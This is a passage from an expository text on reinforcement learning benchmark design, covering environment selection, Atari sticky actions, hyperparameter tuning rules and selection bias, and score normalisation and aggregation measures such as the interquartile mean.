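The standard instances work fairly well here, since they rank the algorithms in the same order as the first-place percentages. But SAC lost in 57% of the suites. The choice of instance would probably matter less in a suite of 50 tasks than in a suite of three.

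Using a family of environments still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which parameter values to include and how much weight to give each instance. Across five random weightings of the CartPole instances, PPO was the best algorithm under one and the worst under another. The weights must have been very uneven to have so large an effect. A city can base the weights for traffic-light control on a count of its intersections, but CartPole has no real-world set of poles to count.

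Tasks can also be generated mathematically. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) start with a policy and a value function and construct a noisy system for which that policy is optimal. They can vary the parameters to produce families of such systems, which gives a well-defined population of tasks. Because the optimal policy is known, researchers can measure how far an algorithm falls short of the best possible score, which they usually can't do on Atari games or robots. Success on these artificial systems may not carry over to more familiar tasks.

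### Sticky actions and the new Atari games

An environment can also change while keeping its name. The largest such change in Atari came from Machado and colleagues, who introduced sticky actions in 2017. If the agent chooses action $a$ at frame $t$, the emulator carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out at the previous frame. The delay is short. An agent that keeps choosing the same new action waits a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds of play. If each decision lasts four frames, the old action fills all four only once in 256 decisions.

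Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how far an agent could get by memorising. The Brute records what is on the screen but otherwise ignores it. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried and mostly repeats the best one, with an occasional random change. In an earlier study, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

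| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN in the original versions of Asterix and Space Invaders but loses badly in both with sticky actions. DQN's scores hardly change, so sticky actions seem to penalise memorisation without making the games much harder for an agent that reacts to the screen.

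Other researchers had already tried starting each episode with a random number of idle frames, or replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. Idle frames have no effect in Freeway, and methods like the Brute still do well because everything after the start is predictable. Random actions can be disastrous in Qbert, where a single wrong jump takes the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the character lands, which will probably prevent the unwanted jump.

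SLM Lab's 2019 scores come from games without sticky actions and its 2026 scores from games with them. SLM Lab tells users to expect scores 10–40% lower on the new versions, and mentions changes to frame skipping and to the rules for ending an episode. But of the 56 games that appear in both tables, PPO's score fell on 31 and rose on 25.

| Game | PPO, 2019 | PPO, 2026 | New score ÷ old score |
|---|---|---|---|
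| Defender | 534,639 | 47,895 | 0.09 |
| Demon Attack | 121,172 | 19,370 | 0.16 |
| Breakout | 443 | 326 | 0.74 |
| Qbert | 13,460 | 15,460 | 1.15 |
| Bowling | 31.6 | 45.0 | 1.42 |
| Kangaroo | 4,989 | 10,660 | 2.14 |
| Zaxxon | 641 | 9,523 | 14.9 |

SLM Lab lists Bowling among the games that became much harder, yet PPO's score on it rose. The developers had also rewritten the network code and tried different settings by then, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of each change in score is due to the game. Sticky actions are probably not the main cause of the largest falls. When Machado and colleagues compared their results with earlier published ones, they saw lower scores only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong. On Atlantis, PPO's score fell from 2.1 million to 848,000. Hundal and colleagues got almost exactly the lower score from the original PPO code with a time limit, so a time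 limit is the likely cause.

Readers therefore cannot use a fixed factor to convert old scores into new ones. Someone who wants to compare a 2026 algorithm with a 2019 one has to retrain the older one on the new games.

### Leaving out the hard games

In their early 2026 runs, SLM Lab's developers skipped Adventure, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, five Atari games they describe as "hard exploration". The choice is understandable because each run takes two to three hours on a graphics processor, and the 2019 agents had learned almost nothing on most of these games. On Venture, for instance, PPO had averaged only 11.84 points.

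Omitting the five games makes little difference for the algorithms in the 2019 table. Without them, PPO would have led on 27 of 57 games (47%) instead of 30 of 62 (48%), and plain DQN would have lost its only win, on Private Eye. But the omission would matter a great deal for an algorithm designed to explore. Taïga and colleagues found that exploration bonuses helped most on Montezuma's Revenge, so a suite without that game would miss their main benefit.

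Dropping tasks can change an average. For example, two hypothetical algorithms, X and Y, both solve tasks A and B, both fail on E and F, and differ only on C and D.

| Task | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 40 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

| Tasks in the suite | Mean of X | Mean of Y | Gap in points | X's lead as a percentage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
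| All six | 53.3 | 48.3 | 5 | 10% |
| Without the failures (E, F) | 80 | 72.5 | 7.5 | 10% |
| Without the solved tasks (A, B) | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 33% |
| Only C and D | 60 | 45 | 15 | 33% |

X's average lead in points triples between the first row and the last, although neither algorithm has changed. The total difference is 30 points in every row, and dropping tied tasks only divides it by a smaller number of tasks. Dropping E and F also makes both algorithms look much more capable, with X's average rising from 53 to 80.

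X stays ahead of Y throughout, but omitting tasks can still change how a later algorithm ranks. Suppose the designers drop E and F, and someone then develops algorithm Z, which scores 100, 100, 50, 30, 60 and 0 on the six tasks. Z would come first on the full suite, with an average of 56.7, but it comes last on the remaining four tasks, with an average of 70. The designers dropped E because every algorithm available to them failed it, but that was no longer true once Z existed.

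Concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty makes sense when money is short. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which covers benchmarks for AI agents in general, reports that such tasks preserve the full ranking better than a random selection does. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, keeps hard tasks by offering each one at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a spider-like robot must keep one more leg off the ground at each level. Most existing methods can learn something useful at the lowest level, and the highest leaves room for better algorithms.

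### More environments and more kinds

SLM Lab's 2019 suite had 77 environments, but 62 were Atari games. An algorithm that did well on Atari would have won most of the comparisons even if it had failed every robot task. Adding more games would have made the suite larger without providing more information about performance on robot tasks.

Basic statistics gives a rough idea of how much similar tasks add. Suppose that the gap between two algorithms varies equally on every task, and that the gaps on any two tasks of the same kind have correlation $\rho$. Then $n$ tasks of that kind are worth only

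$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 tasks of one kind are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth no more than two. Twelve tasks divided among three unrelated kinds, with four of each, are worth 4.8. The number of training runs is the same in both cases.

Nearly identical environments are easy to add to a benchmark. Many Atari games have switches for difficulty and game mode. Machado and colleagues made these available to researchers, creating dozens of new environments that they describe as very similar to the old ones. These environments are useful for studying whether an agent can transfer what it has learned from one version to the next, but they add little variety to a benchmark that ranks algorithms.

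Whole benchmarks can overlap in the same way. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, adding them to a suite one at a time. It defines each new benchmark's value as its usefulness on its own multiplied by $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in its scores that the benchmarks already in the suite can predict. The last four benchmarks added only 4.4% of the total value. The exact figure depends on this definition and on the order in which the benchmarks are added.

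Designers can't rely on names or appearances to tell which environments are of the same kind, as the two Hoppers show. Atari games share a console, a screen size and a joystick, yet the same agents don't do best on all of them. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares the ranking of eight agents on each of 57 Atari games with their overall ranking. On 15 of the games, at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents were in the opposite order. A suite with many of these 15 games could have a different winner, but designers can identify such games only after somebody has trained several agents on all 57.

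## Tuning hyperparameters fairly

After fixing the code and environments, a benchmark's designer still has to choose hyperparameters for each algorithm. Tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the one that scores best. An algorithm that gets more tuning than the others will usually score higher, so a benchmark needs a rule for how much tuning each algorithm gets and on which environments.

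### Five tuning rules

| Rule | What the designer does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | runs every algorithm with the settings that come with the library | How well does the algorithm work for someone who doesn't tune it? |
| One configuration for the suite | tries several configurations on every environment and keeps the one with the best average | Does any single setting work on all these tasks? |
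| One configuration per environment | keeps the best configuration for each environment separately | How well can the algorithm do when someone tunes it for the task? |
| Tuning on some environments, testing on others | picks the configuration on a few tasks and reports scores on the rest | Will the settings carry over to a new task? |
| Tuning as part of the algorithm | counts all the experience or computing time that the search used | How well can someone do on a new task with a fixed total budget? |

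The choice of rule can determine which algorithm wins. Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, each have three configurations, scored on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Configuration | X, task 1 | X, task 2 | Y, task 1 | Y, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the defaults, Y wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Y also wins, by 0.8 to 0.7, if each algorithm must use one configuration for both tasks. If each algorithm can use a different configuration for each task, X wins by 0.95 to 0.85. If the algorithms are tuned on task 1 and tested on task 2, X keeps its default and scores 0.1, while Y scores 0.8. X is therefore the better choice for someone who plans to tune carefully for one task, and Y is better for someone who wants a single setting for many tasks.

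To count tuning as part of the algorithm, the designer also needs to know how much training the search took. X's score of 0.95 took six training runs, and its default score took two.

### PPO's lambda on Atari

SLM Lab's Atari runs of January 2026 mixed two of these rules. PPO could have a different configuration for each game, while A2C had one configuration for all of them. The setting that varied was lambda, which controls how far ahead rewards count when PPO estimates the advantage of an action. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, in which lambda sets the weight of each estimate $\hat A^{(n)}$ based on $n$ actual rewards:

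$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\left(\hat A^{(1)} + \lambda \hat A^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat A^{(3)} + \dots\right)$$

The average number of rewards in the blend is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 for the default lambda of 0.95, about seven for 0.85 and about three for 0.70. A high lambda depends less on the critic but includes more of the random variation in later rewards.

SLM Lab published the scores for every value of lambda that the developers tried. These are some of them:

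| Game | A2C | PPO, λ = 0.95 | PPO, λ = 0.85 | PPO, λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 273 | 191 | 292 | 327 |
| Enduro | 681 | 414 | 898 | 872 |
| Kung Fu Master | 23,006 | 18,973 | 28,334 | 29,068 |
| Road Runner | 29,810 | 24,204 | 37,015 | not tried |
| Robotank | 2.80 | 20.07 | 8.24 | 2.59 |
| Elevator Action | 731 | 5,446 | 363 | 3,933 |

The main table reports only PPO's best score for each game, so PPO beats A2C on all six. With the default lambda, PPO would have lost on the first four. On Breakout, PPO's three settings average 270, almost the same as A2C's 273, so a user who picked a setting at random would have no reason to prefer PPO.

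The overall result is less sensitive to lambda. PPO leads on 47 of the 58 games with its best lambda and on 43 with its default. The best value varies by game. Of the 18 games run with all three values, 0.95 is best on nine, 0.85 on six and 0.70 on three.

The developers tried one value of PPO's lambda on 19 games, two on 21 and three on 18, for a total of 115 configurations, compared with 58 for A2C. They ran each configuration with four seeds. This version of A2C uses the same kind of advantage estimate, so it also has a lambda, and trying other values might have raised its scores too. On Breakout, PPO's result took 120 million frames of training, while A2C's took 40 million.

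### Why the best of several scores is too high

Reporting the best of several scores also tends to overstate how well the top configuration would do if someone trained it again. Each score is an average over a few seeds, so it includes some luck, and the configuration that comes first is often one that had good luck.

Suppose that a researcher tries several configurations that are in fact equally good, with an average return of 2,000. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 600, so an average over four seeds has a standard error of 600/√4 = 300. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score will exceed 2,000 by these amounts on average:

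| Configurations tried | Excess with 4 seeds | Excess with 16 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 254 | 127 |
| 10 | 462 | 231 |
| 100 | 752 | 376 |

A researcher who tries ten configurations of a new algorithm and one of an old algorithm would report an average lead of 462 points even if the two algorithms were equally good. The bias is smaller when one configuration is clearly better than the rest, because that configuration would come first without luck.

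In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues add that supervised learning researchers, who work with fixed datasets, can limit this problem with cross-validation, choosing settings by their results on data held back from training. It isn't obvious how to do the same in reinforcement learning, where the agent gathers its own data. Researchers can still run a simple check by training the chosen configuration again with new seeds and reporting only the new scores.

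SLM Lab's instructions similarly tell contributors to rerun the chosen settings rather than report a score from the hyperparameter search. In January, however, the PPO score in the main table was the one used to choose the best lambda.

The SLM Lab runs of February 2026 come close to such a check, because the developers trained PPO again, mostly with the lambda that had scored best in January. On Video Pinball, the January scores were 31,385 with a lambda of 0.95 and 56,746 with 0.70. In February, PPO scored only 38,370 with 0.70, about a third less. The January score may have been partly luck, but the developers had also rewritten the network code, which may have caused the drop instead. They did not run 0.95 again, so it is unclear whether 0.70 is better on this game.

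The other games show little sign of a large bias. On 37 games, the developers chose among two or three values in January and used the chosen value again in February. PPO's score fell on 20 of these games (on Breakout by less than a point) and rose on 17. On another 18 games they had tried only one value, so no selection bias was expected, and the score fell on nine and rose on nine. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

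PPO also kept its lead over A2C on Breakout, Enduro, Kung Fu Master and Road Runner in February, with scores close to January's or higher, so the gains from changing lambda on those games look real. The remaining objection is that A2C was never tuned in the same way.

### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

The bias can be much larger when a search uses very few seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested this with three automatic tuning methods. Random search draws each configuration at random. DEHB tries many configurations in short runs, gives longer runs only to the best, and creates new configurations by mixing good ones. PB2 trains several agents side by side and changes their settings during training. Each method had a budget equal to ten full training runs.

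The researchers then took the configuration each search had picked and trained it on ten seeds the search had not used. The table shows results for PPO on Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The figures are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Seeds per configuration during the search | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
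|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

When each configuration is tuned on a single seed, DEHB looks slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds but is far worse on new seeds. It found configurations that happened to work on the tuning seeds and failed on most others. A paper that reported its own method on the tuning seeds and its rivals on new seeds could show a large advantage that did not exist.

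Extra tuning seeds helped random search here but not DEHB. With SAC on Pendulum, results on new seeds were mostly best with three tuning seeds and often much worse with five or ten. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. Results also varied a lot between searches, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between results on tuning seeds and on new ones.

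The same study shows why leaving an algorithm untuned can be unfair. Eimer and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of DQN, SAC and PPO on small control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots. The worst value of a hyperparameter scored within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually mattered most, but which ones differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate was most important on Acrobot, the clipping limit on Pendulum and lambda on the grid worlds.

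A careful search can be small. On three games from Procgen, a suite with randomly generated levels, the published settings for the IDAAC algorithm came from 810 tuning runs. The tuning method DEHB found settings that ranked slightly better on average, with budgets of 16 and 64 runs. Random search did worse than the published settings. Because these averages cover only three games and three searches per game, they are stronger evidence that DEHB's settings are about as good as the published ones than that they are better. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new algorithm and its rivals the same search space and tuning budget, and using separate seeds for the final test.

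### One configuration for every task

A designer can avoid much of the search by allowing each algorithm only one configuration for the whole suite. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, set out a procedure for this with four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every environment with a few seeds, such as three.
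2. Rescale each score to the share of all runs on that environment, by any algorithm or configuration, that did worse.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average over the environments.
4. Train that configuration again with many more seeds, and report those results.

The first step can use little compute because good luck on one environment tends to offset bad luck on another. The last step removes most of the bias from choosing the best hyperparameters, since the final scores come from new runs.

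To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues trained four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs of every configuration. They treated the ranking from all this data as correct. Then they drew small samples of runs to imitate 10,000 papers, and counted how often a paper would get the order of the algorithms wrong. When each paper tuned separately for every environment, the error rates were:

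| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| CartPole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With one configuration for all six tasks, three runs per configuration were enough to find the correct overall order in all 10,000 imitation papers. Comparing this result with the table somewhat overstates the procedure's advantage, because the table covers the order on each task alone, and an average over six tasks is easier to estimate. The imitation papers also used 250 runs for the final step. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-environment procedure was less consistent on single tasks too.

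Using one configuration for every task can also reveal failures that separate tuning hides. One of the four algorithms, a version of DQN with a different loss, looked reliable when each task had its own settings. With a single configuration, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the settings that gave the best average across tasks were poor ones for those two.

Patterson and colleagues also used the procedure to compare two kinds of noise in DDPG, which explores by adding noise to its actions. Its inventors used noise that drifts gradually. Later researchers used independent noise at each step and reported, with little evidence, that this made no difference. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations on 28 simulated control tasks with three runs each, then trained the best ones with 30 runs per task. The drifting noise did better on only ten of the 28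 tasks, and the overall difference was not meaningful.

### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

The gap between separate tuning and one shared configuration is informative in itself. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to define an algorithm's sensitivity. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the normalised score of configuration $h$ on environment $e$, and let $N$ be the number of environments. Then

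$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h)\ -\ \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score when each environment uses its own best configuration, and the second is the highest average score that a single configuration achieves across all environments. In the invented example above, X has a sensitivity of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and Y has 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. A sensitivity of zero means that one configuration does as well as tuning separately for each environment.

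Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants of it that rescale the observations, the advantages or the critic's targets. Programmers often add such rescaling hoping that one setting will suit more tasks. The team tried five values for each of four hyperparameters (lambda, the entropy bonus, and the learning rates of the actor and the critic), which gave 625 configurations. Testing all seven algorithms in every configuration on five simulated robots, with 200 seeds each, took more than 4.3 million runs.

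No variant both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantages improved PPO's score when it was tuned separately for each environment, but they also made it more sensitive. With the usual method, which subtracts the average advantage in each small batch and divides by the standard deviation, the score rose by more than the sensitivity. With the other two, the sensitivity rose by more, so the score of the best shared configuration fell. Those two methods would therefore count as improvements in a benchmark that tunes for every environment, but as harmful in one that allows only a single configuration.

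The team also counted how many hyperparameters a user must tune separately for each robot to reach 95% of the best possible score. Some variants needed only three of the four. The ranking of the variants sometimes changed with the number of hyperparameters the user could tune.

With 200 seeds per configuration, luck can explain little of this. The suite is a bigger limitation, because all five robots are walkers, hoppers or swimmers from the same simulator. Adkins and colleagues found that leaving out any one robot hardly changed how the variants compared with plain PPO. But a benchmark designer could lower an algorithm's measured sensitivity by adding easy tasks where almost any setting works, so a sensitivity score is meaningful only for the suite it was measured on.

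### Settings that don't carry over

Many researchers tune on a few environments and use the resulting settings on the rest, as Bellemare and colleagues did with Atari games. This guards against fitting the settings to the test environments, but which algorithm comes out best may depend heavily on which environments are used for tuning. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of their six small tasks, the ranking of the four algorithms changed greatly depending on which two they chose, even with 100 runs per configuration.

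Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested the same assumption on 26 Atari games. They varied 12 hyperparameters in two descendants of DQN, with five seeds, for a total of about 108,000 runs. One of the agents was DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for very short training. Both agents trained for either 100,000 decisions or 10 million decisions (40 million frames).

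To summarise the results, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter in every situation and measured how far each value moved. If a hyperparameter has $m$ possible values, a value's movement is

$$\frac{\text{worst rank} - \text{best rank}}{m - 1}$$

The score is the average movement over all the values. A score of zero means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs tuning again.

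Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good settings mostly carry over from one agent to the other, mostly don't carry over from short to long training, and don't carry over between games. Their score supports this less strongly than it seems. All the scores between the two agents are below 0.5, but two unrelated rankings of five values would score 0.4 on average. The study also gives values with overlapping results the same rank, which lowers the scores further. The comparison between games covers 26 rankings instead of two, and the gap between the best and worst of 26 ranks will nearly always be wider than the gap between two.

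The individual results are more convincing. The best batch sizes on Kangaroo were among the worst on Gopher. Few researchers would think of tuning Adam's epsilon, a small constant that mainly keeps the optimiser from dividing by very small numbers, but the ranking of its values changed between short and long training.

DER shows how unfair tuning can distort a comparison. In 2019, the paper that introduced SimPLe, a model-based algorithm, proposed comparing agents after only 100,000 decisions, and SimPLe beat Rainbow there. SimPLe was designed for such short training, whereas Rainbow's settings came from training runs of 200 million frames, which are 500 times as long. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for the short runs, and the result, DER, beat SimPLe.

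### Tuning over an agent's whole lifetime

Researchers usually test each configuration for the full length of training, pick the best, and report its score over that same length. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) argue in the ICML position paper *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* that this makes no sense for agents meant to keep learning indefinitely. An operator can't run a water treatment plant for ten years with each learning rate and then go back to the start with the best one.

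*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes tuning hyperparameters on only a fraction of the agent's lifetime, then keeping them fixed for the rest. In one experiment, DQN moves a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and two parts of its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. When tuned on the first 100,000 steps, or 1% of its lifetime, DQN did well for about that long before its performance collapsed.

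DQN also collapsed on a version of CartPole that never changed, so changes in the task can't be the whole reason. The search had favoured settings that produce fast learning. On the catching task, it picked a learning rate of 0.001 when tuning covered 1% of the lifetime and 0.0001 when tuning covered the whole lifetime. Tuning for longer gradually improved the results.

The rule also changed which algorithms looked good. In the 2025 paper, all algorithms did equally well when tuned over the whole lifetime, so the comparison could not show which of them suited continual learning. When they were tuned on only a fraction of it, algorithms designed to keep learning beat the standard ones. The result doesn't discredit the rankings in most benchmarks, which train agents for a fixed time and then stop, but it is a warning for anyone who tunes on short runs and reports results from long ones.

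### Random search and early stopping

A grid search with three values for each of seven hyperparameters already requires 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations. Random search draws every hyperparameter independently from a range, and the researcher can stop after any number of trials. It also tests more values of each hyperparameter. Nine random trials test nine learning rates, for example, while a 3 × 3 grid tests only three. This helps when one or two hyperparameters matter far more than the others, as Eimer and colleagues found.

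The chance of success is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the search space gives good results, then $n$ random trials find at least one good configuration with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Ten randomly chosen configurations have a 40% chance of including at least one of the best 5%. The chance rises to 64% with 20 configurations and 95% with 60. Tuning is harder in practice because the researcher also has to recognise the good configuration from noisy results.

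Early stopping saves computing time by abandoning poor trials. In successive halving, all configurations train for a short time, a fixed fraction of the best continue for longer, and the process repeats. With 27 configurations and a reduction factor of three, a search might look like this:

| Stage | Configurations | Each trains up to | New frames in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 100,000 frames | 2.7 million |
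| 2 | 9 | 300,000 frames | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 3 | 900,000 frames | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 million frames | 1.8 million |

The whole search takes 8.1 million frames, whereas training all 27 configurations to the end would take 72.9 million.

On a cluster of machines, this method wastes time because no configuration can advance until every trial in the stage has finished. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced asynchronous successive halving (ASHA), which removes the wait. Whenever a machine is free, ASHA either advances a trial that ranks in the top third of those that have finished the stage so far or starts a new configuration. As *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) explains, some trials may therefore advance that would not have made the top third of the full set. According to the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization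 in Machine Learning* (2024), ASHA often does significantly better in practice than the version that waits.

SLM Lab recommends ASHA for a first, wide search with one seed per configuration. A second search uses four seeds and no early stopping, and a final run produces the score for the table. The developers suggest three or four trials per hyperparameter, so a search over four hyperparameters would have about 16 trials.

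Both versions of successive halving assume that configurations which do well early also do well later. Eimer and colleagues found this broadly true in their experiments, where good settings tended to learn quickly and bad ones soon got worse. But the assumption can fail. Obando-Ceron and colleagues saw rankings change between short and long training, and the learning rates in the lifetime experiments are another counterexample. The first stage should therefore be long enough for slow but good configurations to show some progress.

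### Equal trials, unequal treatment

Giving every algorithm the same number of trials can favour one of them, because algorithms differ in how many hyperparameters they have. Eimer and colleagues searched over 11 for PPO, nine for DQN and seven for SAC, and Adkins and colleagues count 16 in the original DQN and 25 in Rainbow. If each algorithm gets 20 trials, they cover PPO's larger search space less thoroughly than SAC's.

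The search ranges matter at least as much. Suppose that 20% of the search space works well for one algorithm and 2% for another. With 16 random trials each, the search would find a good configuration 97% of the time for the first and 28% of the time for the second. The gap may reflect a real weakness of the second algorithm, or the designer may have chosen ranges that suit it badly. SLM Lab's example search file tries lambda values between 0.9 and 0.98, which excludes the 0.70 that gave PPO its best score on Breakout.

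Trials also take different amounts of computing time. On Atari, SLM Lab's developers measured about 230 frames per second for their off-policy algorithms, such as DQN, and about 1,500 for the others, such as PPO. Giving both the same computing time would therefore allow PPO six trials for every one of DQN's, while giving both the same number of frames would allow equal numbers of trials but take six times as long for DQN. Early stopping can also disadvantage an algorithm that learns slowly at first, by discarding its best configurations in the first stage.

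Earlier tuning is the hardest part to equalise. A well-known algorithm's default settings often come from years of work on the same games and robots, so even a comparison with no new tuning may benefit from thousands of earlier trials for one algorithm and very few for another. A designer can at least publish the search ranges, the number of trials and the full results. Readers can then see whether the ranking changes as the number of trials grows. JumpStart's 160,000 runs provide much more data on this question.

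## Random seeds, averages and rankings

When training ends, a benchmark has one return for every combination of algorithm, environment and seed. SLM Lab's 2019 Atari table summarizes 1,240 returns, from 5 algorithms, 62 environments and 4 seeds. To turn returns into a ranking, researchers rescale them, average them over the environments, estimate how much the averages could vary by chance, and put the algorithms in order. A different choice at any of these steps can change which algorithm ranks first.

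### Putting returns on one scale

A normalised score places a return $R$ between two reference points on the same environment:

$$x = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ref}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Random play scores 0, and a policy that matches the reference scores 1. On Atari, the reference is usually an average human player. Omi and colleagues instead use the average return of the episodes in each offline dataset, and set the zero point from 100 episodes of random play. A score of 1 in JumpStart therefore means performing as well as the data's source, which may have performed poorly.

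The reference can decide a comparison. In SLM Lab's 2019 results, PPO beat DDQN+PER on Breakout (443 to 182) and lost to it on Seaquest (1,715 to 4,405). Suppose a researcher uses one of the two algorithms as the reference for the other:

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN+PER, if PPO counts as 1 | 0.41 | 2.67 | 1.54 |
| PPO, if DDQN+PER counts as 1 | 2.44 | 0.37 | 1.41 |

Whichever algorithm is the reference has the lower average, because a score can rise far above 1 but rarely falls much below 0. The other algorithm's big win on one game therefore outweighs its loss on the second.

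Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a similar distortion on the Procgen games. Papers had divided scores by PPO's, so a few games with very high ratios dominated the averages. The researchers recommend rescaling scores between the estimated lowest and highest on each game instead.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

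Even with a sensible reference, one extreme score can dominate a mean. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both have normalised scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, that score alone adds more than 0.9 to an algorithm's mean, while human-level play on all 55 games would give a mean of 1.

The median is immune to such outliers, but it ignores a lot of other information too. An algorithm can score zero on almost half the tasks without lowering its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest:

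$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\left(x_{(n/4+1)} + \dots + x_{(3n/4)}\right)$$

where $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$ are the scores in order from lowest to highest and $n$ is a multiple of four. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \gamma - \frac{\min(x_{(1)}, \gamma) + \dots + \min(x_{(n)}, \gamma)}{n}$$

A lower gap is better, and scores above the target earn no extra credit. In this invented example, three algorithms each have one normalised score on eight tasks:

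| Algorithm | Scores, lowest first | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 8.0 | **1.35** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.70 | **0.73** | **0.28** |

X has the highest mean because of a single score of 8.0. Y has the highest median, although it fails completely on two tasks and almost completely on a third. Z does fairly well on every task and has the highest IQM and the smallest optimality gap.

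Real results can also be ranked differently depending on the measure. On 55 Atari games with 200 million frames of training, Agarwal and colleagues got different rankings from the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. Recent algorithms had higher typical scores than older ones, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate the IQM by pooling all the runs, without first averaging over seeds. With 57 games and four seeds, it would drop the lowest 57 and the highest 57 of the 228 scores. Most of the dropped low scores would probably come from the hardest games, so an exploration method that helps only on Montezuma's Revenge might not raise the IQM. To measure progress on hard tasks, they suggest also reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of the runs.

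The IQM can also hide an algorithm's failures. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues describe runs in which DQN flew off into space in Lunar Lander or learned to jump straight off the cliff in Cliff World. If fewer than a quarter of an algorithm's runs on a task fail this way, the IQM over that task's runs excludes all the failures. A user who needs every trained agent to work would want to know about them. Patterson and colleagues think the IQM is most useful across environments, where it limits the influence of trivial and near-impossible games.

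### Equal weights and weights from a game

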